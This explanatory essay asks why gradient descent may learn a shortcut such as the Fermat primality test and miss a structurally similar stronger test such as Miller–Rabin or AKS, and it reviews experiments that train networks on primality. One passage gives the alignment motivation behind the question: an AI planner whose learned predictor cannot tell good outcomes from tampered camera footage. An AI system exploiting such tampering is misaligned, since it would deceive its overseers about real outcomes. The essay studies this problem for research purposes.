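# Why gradient descent may learn a shortcut and miss a similar but stronger solution

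## What the question is and the terms it needs

A developer trains a neural network by giving it many inputs with their correct outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network until its own outputs match. Often more than one rule fits the same examples. In shortcut learning, the network learns a rule that works for the examples, and for new inputs like them, but fails on other inputs. In many well-known cases, the shortcut looks nothing like the rule the developer wanted. It is harder to see why training would find the shortcut and miss the intended rule when the two are so similar that a programmer could turn the first into the second with a small edit.

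Leap years are an everyday example. Many people go by the rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The Gregorian calendar makes an exception for century years, which are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The two rules agree from 1901 to 2099. Someone who learned the calendar from those years alone would have no reason to doubt the simpler rule, and a test limited to those years would not reveal the error.

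In general, the question concerns two procedures that give the same answer on almost every input from the training distribution, meaning the source of the training examples and how often it produces each kind of input. A shortcut solution gives the right answer on most or all training inputs but fails on identifiable others. A stronger solution is also right on the inputs where the shortcut fails. A disagreement input is one on which the two give different answers, such as 1900 or 2100 for the leap-year rules.

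An evaluation is the data used to judge the model. It is weak if it contains few or no disagreement inputs, and weak evaluations are easy to build by accident. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and the two rules disagree on three years in each cycle, so the short rule scores 99.25 per cent. A random sample of 100 years from the cycle, with repeats allowed, contains none of those three with probability 0.9925^100, or about 47 per cent. More generally, if disagreement inputs occur at rate ε, an evaluation with m independent inputs contains none with probability (1 − ε)^m. If one input in a million is a disagreement input, an evaluation with 10,000 inputs contains none 99 times in 100.

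### Where the question comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term "shortcut learning" and grouped a scattered set of failures under it. Its examples include image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at the beach. In a toy experiment from the paper, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, but in the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned the location and not the shape.

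At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Geirhos and colleagues point out that no score can separate the three as long as the evaluation pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. This argument does not depend on the network, so it applies to newer networks too. Their 2020 paper traces the idea to earlier work on dataset bias and to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

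The paper's conclusion that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution" is close to a tautology until someone says what makes a solution easy. Geirhos and colleagues leave that largely open, but say it must depend on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. Later work has looked closely at simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions among those that fit the data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) describes this bias as generally helpful but also a possible cause of shortcut learning.

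Grass and cows have little in common as features of a picture. Paul Christiano raised the case of two similar solutions in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. His example is the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass. Better tests exist and are "structurally similar" to it, but Christiano saw no obvious way to transform the Fermat test into one of them automatically. He therefore imagined a world in which gradient descent finds the Fermat test but nobody has an algorithm that can learn a stronger one.

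He cared about this because he worried about AI systems that plan with a learned predictor. Such a predictor might forecast good-looking camera footage both when things go well and when someone has tampered with the camera, with no way to tell the two apart. The primality example is a thought experiment, though, and the post reports no training runs. It also concedes that one learning problem might be easier for gradient descent than the other for reasons that depend on further details. ARC has since moved towards a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output.

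### How gradient descent changes a network

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The network takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. Training changes the weights but usually not the architecture, which is the layout of the layers. If w stands for all the weights, f_w(x) is the network's output on input x.

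The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. One common choice, the squared loss, is

L(w) = (1/n) × the sum over all n examples of (y − f_w(x))²

where y is the correct output for x. Gradient descent begins from random weights and asks of each weight only one thing: if this number grew a little, how fast would the loss rise or fall? The answer is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, dL/dw, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

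new w = old w − τ × dL/dw

The learning rate τ sets the size of the step.

A model with one parameter, f_w(x) = w × x, is trained on a single example in which x = 2 and the correct output y is 6. The parameter w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The model outputs 2, so the error is 4 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is −2 × x × (y − wx) = −2 × 2 × 4 = −16. The update gives w = 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6, so the model outputs 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. A second update brings w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026, and further updates move w towards 3, where the loss is zero.

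Real training updates every weight at once by the same rule. It usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Each step depends only on the slopes at the current weights, so a much better setting far away has no effect on it.

The slope also becomes zero once the loss reaches zero. Suppose a network trains on the years 1901 to 2099 and learns to compute the short leap-year rule exactly. It gets every training answer right, so the squared loss is zero and the weights stop changing. If the training data instead cover the full 400-year cycle with equal frequency, the short rule leaves a loss of 3/400 (counting 1 for a leap year and 0 otherwise). A better setting therefore exists, but only three examples in 400 contribute to the gradient. The developer wants low error on new inputs, while training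 lowers the error on the training examples. Isola (2024) takes this gap as the starting point for the whole subject of generalization in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT.

### Expressible, favoured by the data, reached

A network can learn a shortcut instead of a stronger solution for any of three reasons, which people often confuse. There may be no setting of the weights that computes the stronger solution. Such a setting may exist but do no better than the shortcut on the training data. Or it may exist and have a lower loss, but gradient descent still doesn't reach it.

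A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the parameters computes it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) formally defines a class of functions as expressing a yes-or-no task if it contains a function that answers correctly on every input. The definition does not require that this function can be found from data. It is meaningful only relative to a particular class, since the class of all functions contains everything. In the textbook example, a single artificial neuron of the classic type cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but a larger network can (*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, 2026).

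A sufficiently large network can usually express an efficient procedure such as a primality test. Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) cites the result that if a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can carry out a program, then a network with polynomially many neurons can represent it. When a network is too limited for its target, the failure may show at once. In the setting that *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) analyses, such a network neither memorises nor generalises, and it does badly even on the training data. But a shortcut can hide this symptom, because a network too small for the stronger solution but large enough for the shortcut will still fit nearly all its training examples.

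The data favour the stronger solution only if the training set contains disagreement inputs. Without them, both solutions have the same loss, so something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. The training procedure alone can determine this, as in a model with two weights whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose every training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a correct output of 1. Any pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. If both weights start at zero, the slope of the loss is always three times as steep for w₂ as for w₁, so with small steps the weights grow in that ratio and stop at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The second input then supplies nine tenths of the output, although a model that ignored it could fit the data equally well.

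A function is expressible if some network can compute it, and learnable if a given training procedure can reach it with feasible amounts of data and computation. Proving that a function is expressible does not prove that it is learnable. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own theorem and adds that a network can typically learn fewer functions from a given starting point than it can express. The gap can be very large. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. A network whose size grows only in proportion to the input can compute any of them, yet gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in polynomially many steps. This is a worst-case result, meaning that gradient descent fails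 on some function in the class, even if most are easy to learn.

Multiplication gives a cleaner practical case. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. It had two layers and four attention heads (the units that combine information from different positions in the text), and it trained on 80,800 examples. They ran the training in three ways:

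| Training method | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | About 1% |
| Intermediate steps in the examples at first, then fewer at each stage until none remain | 100% |
| Problems and answers, plus an extra loss for predicting the running sum behind each digit | 99% |

By the end of the second run, the network received only the two numbers and still produced the right product every time, so this architecture can solve the task with the right weights. In the first run, the network got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but it never learned the four middle digits of the answer, and its loss on those digits stayed high. Weights that solve the task would have had a lower loss, but gradient descent did not find them even after 60 passes through the data.

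A network that gets 1 per cent of products right has not found a shortcut in the sense defined above, so the experiment is evidence about how gradient descent searches for a rule, not how it chooses between two that look good. The cause of the failure is disputed. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning dependencies between distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) attributes it to writing the problem as a one-dimensional string, and reports that 321 parameters are enough when the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The effect of model size is also less clear than Bai and colleagues suggest. Their twelve-layer model did no better than the small one, but they cite another group's two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95 per cent.

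### Similar on paper, distant in the weights

Two procedures are structurally similar if they share most of their computational steps, so that a short edit to the written procedure turns one into the other. A network that has learned one is not necessarily close to the other, because gradient descent changes the network's weights rather than the written procedure.

The leap-year rules show why. Suppose a plain network, with separate weights for every connection, receives the four digits of a year. The short rule needs only the last two digits, because a number is divisible by 4 exactly when its last two digits form a number divisible by 4. The full rule can apply the same check to the last two digits, or to the first two if the last two are both zero. (1900 is not a leap year because 19 is not divisible by 4, but 2000 is one because 20 is.) In a programming language, checking the first two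 digits takes one more line, because the program can call the same subroutine again. In the network, the weights that carry out the check are attached to the last two digits, so training has to build a second copy for the first two, along with a switch between the copies. A half-built copy may not lower the loss at all.

Similar solutions can also have weights that are far apart. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Training can even reach a good solution that looks very different from the one a person would write down. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026), a paper about networks that carry out logical rules, derives an exact parameter setting for each set of rules. Gradient descent ended far from that setting, yet accuracy on inputs unlike the training data could still be substantial.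 So a search for the textbook algorithm in the weights may fail even when the network has learned something that works.

No accepted measure yet exists of how far apart two programs are inside a network. *Deep learning as program synthesis* treats this as an unsolved problem of representation. Programs are discrete, and flipping one comparison can change a program's behaviour everywhere, whereas a network's outputs change smoothly as its weights do. Along a continuous path from weights that implement one program to weights that implement another with an extra subroutine, there is no single point at which the subroutine appears. The essay suggests that programs with shared structure may be neighbours in weight space, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones, but it calls this idea speculative. If the idea is right, learning a shortcut could help gradient descent reach the stronger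 solution, provided the training data contain enough inputs on which the two disagree. For any pair of procedures where it is wrong, gradient descent gets no help from the fact that a programmer could turn one into the other with a short edit.

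## The Fermat test and the stronger tests that resemble it

In primality testing, the short edit is easy to write down. The shortcut is the Fermat test, which is Christiano's example. The Miller–Rabin and AKS tests are stronger, and both reuse most of the Fermat test's arithmetic. All three tests classify a whole number n as prime or composite.

*PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) traces a slow but always correct test for primes to the ancient Greeks. The test divides n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, and n is composite if any of them divides it exactly. This takes at most about 31,600 divisions for a number near a billion, but can take 10^50 for a 100-digit number. In an efficient test, the number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits.

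### Remainders, powers and the Fermat test

Calculating modulo n means keeping only the remainder after division by n. For example, 17 ≡ 5 (mod 12), which is why 17:00 is 5 o'clock on a 12-hour clock. Taking remainders at every step of a series of additions and multiplications gives the same result as taking the remainder only at the end, so the numbers in a long calculation need never grow much beyond n². The remainder n − 1 behaves like −1, because adding 1 to it gives n, which has remainder 0.

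The Fermat test rests on Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). To see why, take p = 7 and a = 3. Multiplying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 by 3 gives the remainders 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, which are the same six numbers in another order. Both lists therefore have the same product, although the second contains six extra factors of 3, so 3^6 must be 1 modulo 7. Multiplying both sides of the theorem by a gives a^p ≡ a, which holds for every a, including multiples of p. The test checks this equation:

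1. Pick a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1, called the base.
2. Compute a^n modulo n.
3. Answer "prime" if the result is a, and "composite" if it is anything else.

The Fermat test's answer "composite" is always right, but its answer "prime" can be wrong. Many descriptions, including *Primality Testing* (Valiant and Wootters, 2026), compare a^(n−1) with 1 modulo n instead of comparing a^n with a. The two versions agree whenever a and n have no common factor.

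The test is fast because repeated squaring computes a large power of a in far fewer than n multiplications. For example, computing 3^340 modulo 341 starts with halving 340 repeatedly and rounding down, which gives 170, 85, 42, 21, 10, 5, 2 and 1. The calculation then goes through these exponents in reverse, from 1 to 340. Each step squares the previous remainder, multiplies by 3 if the new exponent is odd, and takes the remainder modulo 341.

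| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 42 | 85 | 170 | 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 341 | 3 | 9 | 243 | 56 | 201 | 163 | 254 | 67 | 56 |

That takes 11 multiplications instead of 339. For a 300-digit number, this method, called repeated squaring, needs at most about 2,000.

The last entry is 56, not 1, so 341 is composite (it is 11 × 31). Base 2 would have given the wrong answer, because 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does its 34th power, 2^340. The textbook chapter *Primes* counts 171 numbers up to 1,000 that pass for base 2, of which only 341, 561 and 645 are composite. Of these three, 341 and 645 fail for base 3, but 561 passes again.

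For most composite numbers, trying more bases works well. Suppose a base b that shares no factor with n fails the test. Multiplying any passing base a by b gives another failing base, because (ab)^(n−1) ≡ 1 × b^(n−1), which is not 1. Different passing bases give different products, so at least half of the bases that share no factor with n fail. Valiant and Wootters use a form of this argument to show that repeating the test d times reduces the chance of error to at most 1 in 2^d. The argument doesn't apply to 561, because every base that shares no factor with 561 passes.

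### Numbers that pass for every base

A Carmichael number is a composite number that passes the Fermat test for every base. Korselt's criterion, which Shallue and Webster (2025), in *Update on Algorithms for Carmichael numbers*, take as their working definition, identifies these numbers from their prime factors. A composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when two conditions hold:

- n is squarefree, meaning that no prime divides it twice;
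- p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n.

The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is a product of three different primes. Subtracting 1 from each prime gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. If a is not a multiple of 17, Fermat's theorem gives a^16 ≡ 1 (mod 17), so a^560 = (a^16)^35 ≡ 1 (mod 17) and a^561 ≡ a (mod 17). If a is a multiple of 17, both sides are 0 mod 17. The same reasoning works for 3 and 11. Since a^561 − a is divisible by all three primes, it is divisible by their product, so a^561 ≡ a (mod 561) for every a.

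Christiano's post gives the divisibility condition but omits the squarefree condition, without which the criterion is wrong. The number 9 meets the divisibility condition, because its only prime factor is 3 and 3 − 1 = 2 divides 9 − 1 = 8. But it fails the Fermat test with base 2, because 2^9 = 512 is 8 modulo 9, not 2. More generally, if p² divides n for a prime p, then n fails the test with base p, because p^n is a multiple of p² and p is not.

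A Carmichael number also needs at least three prime factors. Lynn, in *Carmichael Numbers*, rules out a product of two primes p > q by writing n − 1 as q(p − 1) + (q − 1). If p − 1 divided this sum, it would also have to divide q − 1, which is positive and smaller than p − 1.

The version of the test that compares a^(n−1) with 1 does somewhat better on 561, which fails whenever the base shares a factor with it, as 240 of the 560 possible bases do. That advantage nearly disappears when the prime factors are large. *The Carmichael Numbers up to 10^18* (Pinch, 2006) lists 804,230,935,331,967,001, whose smallest prime factor is 891,001. Only about three bases in a million share a factor with it.

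### Miller–Rabin: checking how the power reached 1

The Miller–Rabin test also uses the fact that, modulo a prime p, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. If x² ≡ 1, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A composite number can divide the product without dividing either factor, so 1 may have other square roots modulo that number.

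To look for such a root, write n − 1 as 2^s × m with m odd. Pick a base a, compute a^m modulo n, and then square the result s times, which ends at a^(n−1). The number n passes if a^m is already 1, or if −1 appears somewhere before the final value. In every other case n is composite. For 561 the factorisation is 560 = 16 × 35, and base 2 gives these values:

| Exponent | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 560 |
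|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The Fermat test uses only the last value, which is 1, and so classifies 561 as prime. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and 560, which proves that 561 is composite. It also yields factors, because 561 divides 66 × 68 but does not divide 66 or 68. The greatest common divisor of 66 and 561 is 33, and that of 68 and 561 is 17.

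A program that runs the Fermat test by repeated squaring has already computed all of these values, because it squares the 35th power to get the 70th, then the 140th, the 280th and the 560th. Miller–Rabin therefore needs no extra multiplications, only comparisons with 1 and −1. Shallue and Webster use this in their search for Carmichael numbers, where they run both tests with a single exponentiation.

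Halving the exponent once and checking that a^((n−1)/2) is 1 or −1 modulo n is a smaller change to the Fermat test, but it is not enough. *Primality Tests*, a set of online notes from Stanford, gives 1729 as an example of a composite number that still passes. Its prime factors are 7, 13 and 19, and 6, 12 and 18 all divide 864, which is half of 1,728. So a^864 is 1 modulo 1729 for every base a that has no factor in common with 1729. Continuing to halve the exponent shows that 1729 is composite, because 2^54 leaves a remainder of 1,065, which is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 1729, while 1,065² leaves 1. The single-halving test is therefore also a shortcut solution, with fewer exceptions than the Fermat test and a form even closer to Miller–Rabin.

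Miller–Rabin can still err if the base is unlucky. For example, 561 passes with base 50, because 50^35 leaves a remainder of 560 when divided by 561, which is equivalent to −1. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases let 561 pass. *Four primality testing algorithms* (Schoof, 2008) proves that for any odd composite number n above 9, at most a quarter of the bases that share no factor with n let it pass. The proof is shortest for Carmichael numbers, which matter most here. If n has t different prime factors, the share of these bases that let it pass is at most 2^(1−t), and a Carmichael number has at least three, so the share is at most 1/4. Testing ten independent random bases reduces the chance of error to below one in a million for any odd composite n above 9.

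*Finding primes & proving primality*, on the PrimePages reference site, credits the bound to Monier and Rabin in 1980 but wrongly takes it to mean that three out of four numbers that pass are prime. The bound applies to a fixed composite number tested with a random base. The share of primes among the numbers that pass depends on which numbers one tests. For randomly chosen large numbers, that share is far above three quarters, because most composites pass for much less than a quarter of bases.

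### AKS: putting a polynomial in place of the base

The AKS test, named after Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, extends Fermat's theorem from numbers to polynomials. If a and n have no common factor, then n is prime if and only if

(X + a)^n ≡ X^n + a (mod n)

Here X is a symbol and not a number, so the two sides match only if the coefficients of every power of X match. With a = 1 and n = 5, the left side is

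X^5 + 5X^4 + 10X^3 + 10X^2 + 5X + 1

All the middle coefficients are multiples of 5, which leaves X^5 + 1, as the identity requires. With n = 4, the expansion is

X^4 + 4X^3 + 6X^2 + 4X + 1

Modulo 4 this becomes X^4 + 2X^2 + 1, and the extra term 2X^2 shows that 4 is composite. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an extra term remains for every composite n, because the coefficient of X^q is not a multiple of n when q is a prime factor of n. No extra term remains when n is prime, because all the middle binomial coefficients are then multiples of n.

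The identity has no exceptions, but checking it directly is even slower than dividing by every number up to √n, because (X + a)^n has n + 1 coefficients. Setting X^r = 1 for some small number r avoids this. Exponents then wrap around, so that X^(r+1) becomes X, and no polynomial has more than r coefficients. Repeated squaring works as it does in the Fermat test, but on polynomials instead of numbers.

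Setting X^r = 1 throws information away, and some composites then pass. The extreme case is r = 1, where X itself equals 1 and the identity shrinks to (a + 1)^n ≡ a + 1. This is the Fermat test for base a + 1, so every Carmichael number passes. For 561 and a = 1, the congruence still holds with r = 4. With r = 5 it fails. The right side is X + 1, because 561 is one more than a multiple of 5, but the left side is

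67 + 67X + 528X^2 + 495X^3 + 528X^4

Christiano's short description of a randomised AKS test asks only for "some small number r", but the choice clearly matters. The deterministic algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues chooses it as follows, with logarithms to base 2:

1. If n is a perfect power, such as 9 or 125, answer "composite".
2. Find the smallest r for which the first power of n to leave remainder 1 modulo r has an exponent above (log n)².
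3. If any number up to r has a common factor with n that is greater than 1 and smaller than n, answer "composite".
4. If n is no larger than r, answer "prime".
5. Check the congruence for every a from 1 to √φ(r) × log n, where φ(r) counts the numbers up to r that have no factor in common with r. If it ever fails, answer "composite".
6. Otherwise answer "prime".

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct answer for every n without random choices. For 561, it would stop at step 3 because 3 is a factor. But the procedure can take a lot of computation. For a prime near a billion, step 5 involves a minimum of nearly 900 congruences, each between polynomials with about 900 coefficients. *Primality Tests* calls such deterministic algorithms currently impractical.

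### The tests side by side

Every prime passes all three tests. The tests differ in what they add to the basic exponentiation and in which composites can pass.

| Test | Shared with the Fermat test | Added | Errors on composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | Raises a base to a power by repeated squaring and compares the result | Nothing | Carmichael numbers pass for every base; other composites pass for at most half of the bases with no factor in common with n |
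| Miller–Rabin | The same exponentiation of the same base | Comparisons with 1 and −1 during the last squarings | Any odd composite above 9 passes for at most a quarter of the bases with no factor in common with n |
| AKS | Repeated squaring, applied to X + a | Polynomial multiplication, a choice of r, a check for perfect powers, a search for small factors, and many values of a | None |

Turning the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin takes a much smaller edit than turning it into the AKS test. AKS keeps the exponentiation loop but replaces every multiplication inside it with polynomial multiplication.

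### How rare the disagreements are

PrimePages' *How Many Primes are There?* gives 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and Pinch gives 646 Carmichael numbers in the same range, or about one for every 79,000 primes and one for every 1.5 million whole numbers. A Fermat test that tries enough bases to catch all other composites would therefore be right on more than 99.9999 per cent of inputs below a billion. An evaluation with a million random numbers from this range would contain no Carmichael number about half the time.

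Carmichael numbers become even rarer as numbers grow. Below 10^18, the same two sources give 1,401,644 Carmichael numbers and about 2.5 × 10^16 primes, or about one Carmichael number for every 18 billion primes. But there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers (Valiant and Wootters cite a 1994 proof by Alford, Granville and Pomerance), so a list of exceptions can repair the Fermat test only up to some limit.

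A Fermat test that always uses base 2 makes more mistakes than one that uses many bases. PrimePages counts 21,853 composites below 25 billion that pass the base 2 test, and PrimePages' *Carmichael number* counts 2,163 Carmichael numbers in that range. Using enough other bases would therefore remove about nine in ten of these errors, but the Carmichael numbers would remain, and catching them needs a different procedure.

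These rates apply to numbers drawn at random, and a search can change them. Christiano imagines someone who uses the Fermat test to find a large prime with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may end with a Carmichael number. In Pinch's count up to 10^17, about 99 per cent of Carmichael numbers leave remainder 1 modulo 12, compared with about a quarter of primes, so even this mild requirement makes Carmichael numbers roughly four times as common relative to primes.

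### How long the stronger tests took to find

Christiano saw no obvious way to strengthen the Fermat test automatically, so developers whose model had learned it might have to train the model again to get a better test. That could be a harder learning problem, because the better tests are more complex. But he thought someone might find a compact description of the change from the Fermat test to a better one, particularly to AKS, that uses fewer parameters than the Fermat test.

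The worked examples show how much an automatic procedure would have to add to the Fermat test. The program for the Fermat test already computes 67 when testing 561, but nothing in the program marks this value as important. Recognising its importance requires knowing that 1 has only two square roots modulo a prime, a fact the Fermat test never uses. AKS looks more promising, since setting X to 1 in its central congruence gives the Fermat test. An automatic procedure could try replacing numbers with polynomials. It would still have to find a suitable r and the right set of values for a, and the proof that these are enough takes up most of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues.

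Christiano also argues from history. For many years people had the Fermat test and no efficient test that avoided its errors. An automatic method for strengthening it, one that used no facts about numbers, would have produced something that he says humanity did not know until the 1970s. The dates broadly support him, although they vary with whether one counts the discovery or the journal article:

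| Test | Discovery | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Solovay–Strassen | 1974 | 1977 |
| Miller | 1975 | 1976 |
| Rabin | Soon after Miller | 1980 |
| AKS | 2002 | 2004 |

The Solovay–Strassen test, from the same family, compares a^((n−1)/2) with the Jacobi symbol, a value of 1, −1 or 0 that a computer can find quickly without factoring n. Lynn explains that a composite number passes with probability at most 1/2, and that every base that exposes a composite under this test also exposes it under Miller–Rabin. Miller's original version used no random bases, but its guarantee depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved. Rabin removed that dependence by choosing bases at random. Work on the polynomial identity also came in two stages, beginning with a randomised test that Agrawal and Biswas published in 1999.

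"Until the 1970s" is slightly too late, because Schoof credits the basic algorithm behind Miller–Rabin to a 1966/67 paper by Artjuhov. Lecture slides by Shallue and Webster (2024), titled *Carmichael numbers*, credit Šimerka with listing all seven of the exceptions below 10,000 in 1885, although *Primes* names Robert Carmichael as the first to produce such numbers, in 1912. About eighty years passed between that first list of disagreement inputs and the first efficient procedure that handled them.

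That gap is weak evidence about how hard the step is. Few people had a reason to test very large numbers before computers. Agrawal and colleagues date intensive work on efficient primality testing to the rise of complexity theory in the 1960s, and the randomised tests followed within about fifteen years. Mathematicians also wanted a proof, while training requires only a procedure that lowers the network's loss. On the other hand, mathematicians already had the theory of square roots modulo n, which a network trained on labelled numbers starts without.

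## What networks learn when trained on primality and related functions

Christiano's thought experiment starts with a network that has already learned the Fermat test. A limited literature search found no experiment in which a network learned this test by gradient descent. Some researchers have trained networks to tell primes from composites, and others have trained them on modular powers, the main computation in the Fermat test.

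*Exploring Prime Number Classification* (2024), one of the direct attempts, uses an ordinary network with a very sparse encoding of the input. According to its full title, the network achieves a high recall rate, meaning that it recognises most primes. Both the Fermat test and a rule that always answers "prime" recognise every prime, so we cannot tell from recall alone which rule a network has learned.

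The Fermat test also requires many successive steps. For a 100-digit number, repeated squaring takes about 330 squarings, and each one needs the result of the one before. A transformer performs a fixed number of successive steps, which depends on its number of layers, usually a few dozen. No known method shortens the calculation that much. A transformer of ordinary depth may therefore be unable to perform the test on such long numbers, whatever its weights. If so, we could infer little about gradient descent from its failure to learn the test.

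### Training on 100-digit numbers

The clearest evidence comes from *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025), which gave several learning methods 200 labelled 100-digit numbers, half prime and half composite. All the composites ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as large primes do, so the methods could not rule out a prime from the last digit. The paper measured accuracy on 10,000 new numbers, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

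Three transformers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch, scored 52.7, 54.5 and 58.8 per cent. Starting from pretrained weights hardly helped. Since 200 examples are very few, Singhal and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer with 75 million parameters on larger sets, going through the data 1,000 times. It scored 56.4 per cent on new numbers with 1,000 training examples, 59.7 with 10,000 and 59.9 with 100,000. In all three runs it got every training example right.

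A very simple rule would have done better. Suppose the rule answers "composite" for multiples of 3 and "prime" for everything else. It is right about every prime in the data. Among 100-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, one in three is a multiple of 3 and only about one in ninety is prime, so multiples of 3 make up 33.7 per cent of the composites. With equal numbers of primes and composites, the rule scores

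0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 33.7% ≈ 67%

Checking for every prime factor below 100 raises the score to about 85 per cent, and checking up to 1,000 raises it to about 90. These rules are all shortcuts and are much cruder than the Fermat test.

| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy on new 100-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Best transformer trained from scratch | 200 | 58.8% |
| Best pretrained transformer after further training | 200 | 58.9% |
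| XGBoost (decision trees) | 200 | 61.8% |
| 75-million-parameter transformer | 100,000 | 59.9% |
| "Composite if divisible by 3" (calculated) | None | 67% |
| "Composite if divisible by a prime below 100" (calculated) | None | 85% |
| Language model proposing programs | 200 | 100% |

Divisibility by 3 is easy for people because they know to add up the digits, but the rule is hard for a network to discover because changing any one of the hundred digits can change the answer. Parity has the same property, and the transformers in these experiments also stayed near 50 per cent on the parity of 100 bits. Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of steps a form of gradient descent needs to learn parity.

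It is harder to explain why the scores were as high as 60 per cent. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored 61.8 per cent, although each branch of its trees checks at most seven digits. In a fair sample of 100-digit primes and composites, seven digits would give almost no information about primality because, whatever those digits were, the other 93 would make the number a multiple of 3, 7 or 11 about as often as usual. Singhal and colleagues say that methods like XGBoost exploit "shallow cues", but do not name one for primality. An accidental difference in how the primes and composites were generated would explain the score, and the transformers may have picked up the same difference instead of learning anything about primes.

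Some training choices also remain untested. Singhal and colleagues tried many learning rates and batch sizes when training from scratch on parity, pattern matching and palindromes, but not on primality. The run with 100,000 examples used a single learning rate. Better settings might get a network as far as divisibility by 3. Scores were flat between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, which suggests that more data of the same kind would not.

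### A language model that proposes programs

The method that scored 100 per cent prompts GPT-5 to write a short Python function that fits a hundred of the labelled numbers, instead of training a network on them. The prompt does not mention primes. GPT-5 writes up to five programs, and the method keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other hundred numbers. In one run described in the paper, GPT-5 began with rules about digits, moved on to multiples of small primes and ended with the Miller–Rabin test.

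GPT-5 had already been trained on text about primality tests, and Singhal and colleagues describe the language model as a source of prior knowledge. Their guarantee depends on the probability p that a proposed program is accurate. To find an accurate program with probability 1 − δ, the method needs roughly log(1/δ)/p proposals, which is impractical if p is tiny. For primality, p is large because mathematicians published the answer decades ago, so a handful of proposals is enough. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 can recognise primes from a hundred examples. It provides little evidence about whether a search that starts without number theory would find Miller–Rabin, which is the subject of Christiano's argument from history.

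A language model can fail to recognise a function from labelled examples even when the function was in its training data. In another task, the label depended on the parity of the output bits of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, applied to the input. GPT-5's training data very probably covered SHA-256 too, but the method scored 50.1 per cent, because the labels look random and the function can't be identified from them.

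Singhal and colleagues also tried a shifted task, in which the label says whether x + 47 is prime. The program method scored 80.6 per cent, against 65.4 for the best alternative, and they interpret this as a sign that it often finds the underlying structure. But the programs may have checked only the last digit of x, since a large x + 47 can be prime only if x ends in 0, 2, 4 or 6. If the composites in the shifted task could end in any digit, this rule would score 80 per cent by classifying every prime and six in ten composites correctly. The paper describes its restriction on last digits only for the unshifted task, and the same restriction on x would make every x + 47 even. Averaging runs that found the shift with runs that missed it could also give a score near 80 per cent, so we can't tell from the score what the programs computed.

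GPT-5 proposed Miller–Rabin, a stronger test than the Fermat test, because people who write about primality recommend it. Nothing in the examples favoured it. Carmichael numbers are so rare at this length that a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none, so a program that ran the Fermat test with a few bases would also have scored 100 per cent. Anyone can confirm that GPT-5 chose Miller–Rabin by reading the program.

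### Powers modulo small numbers

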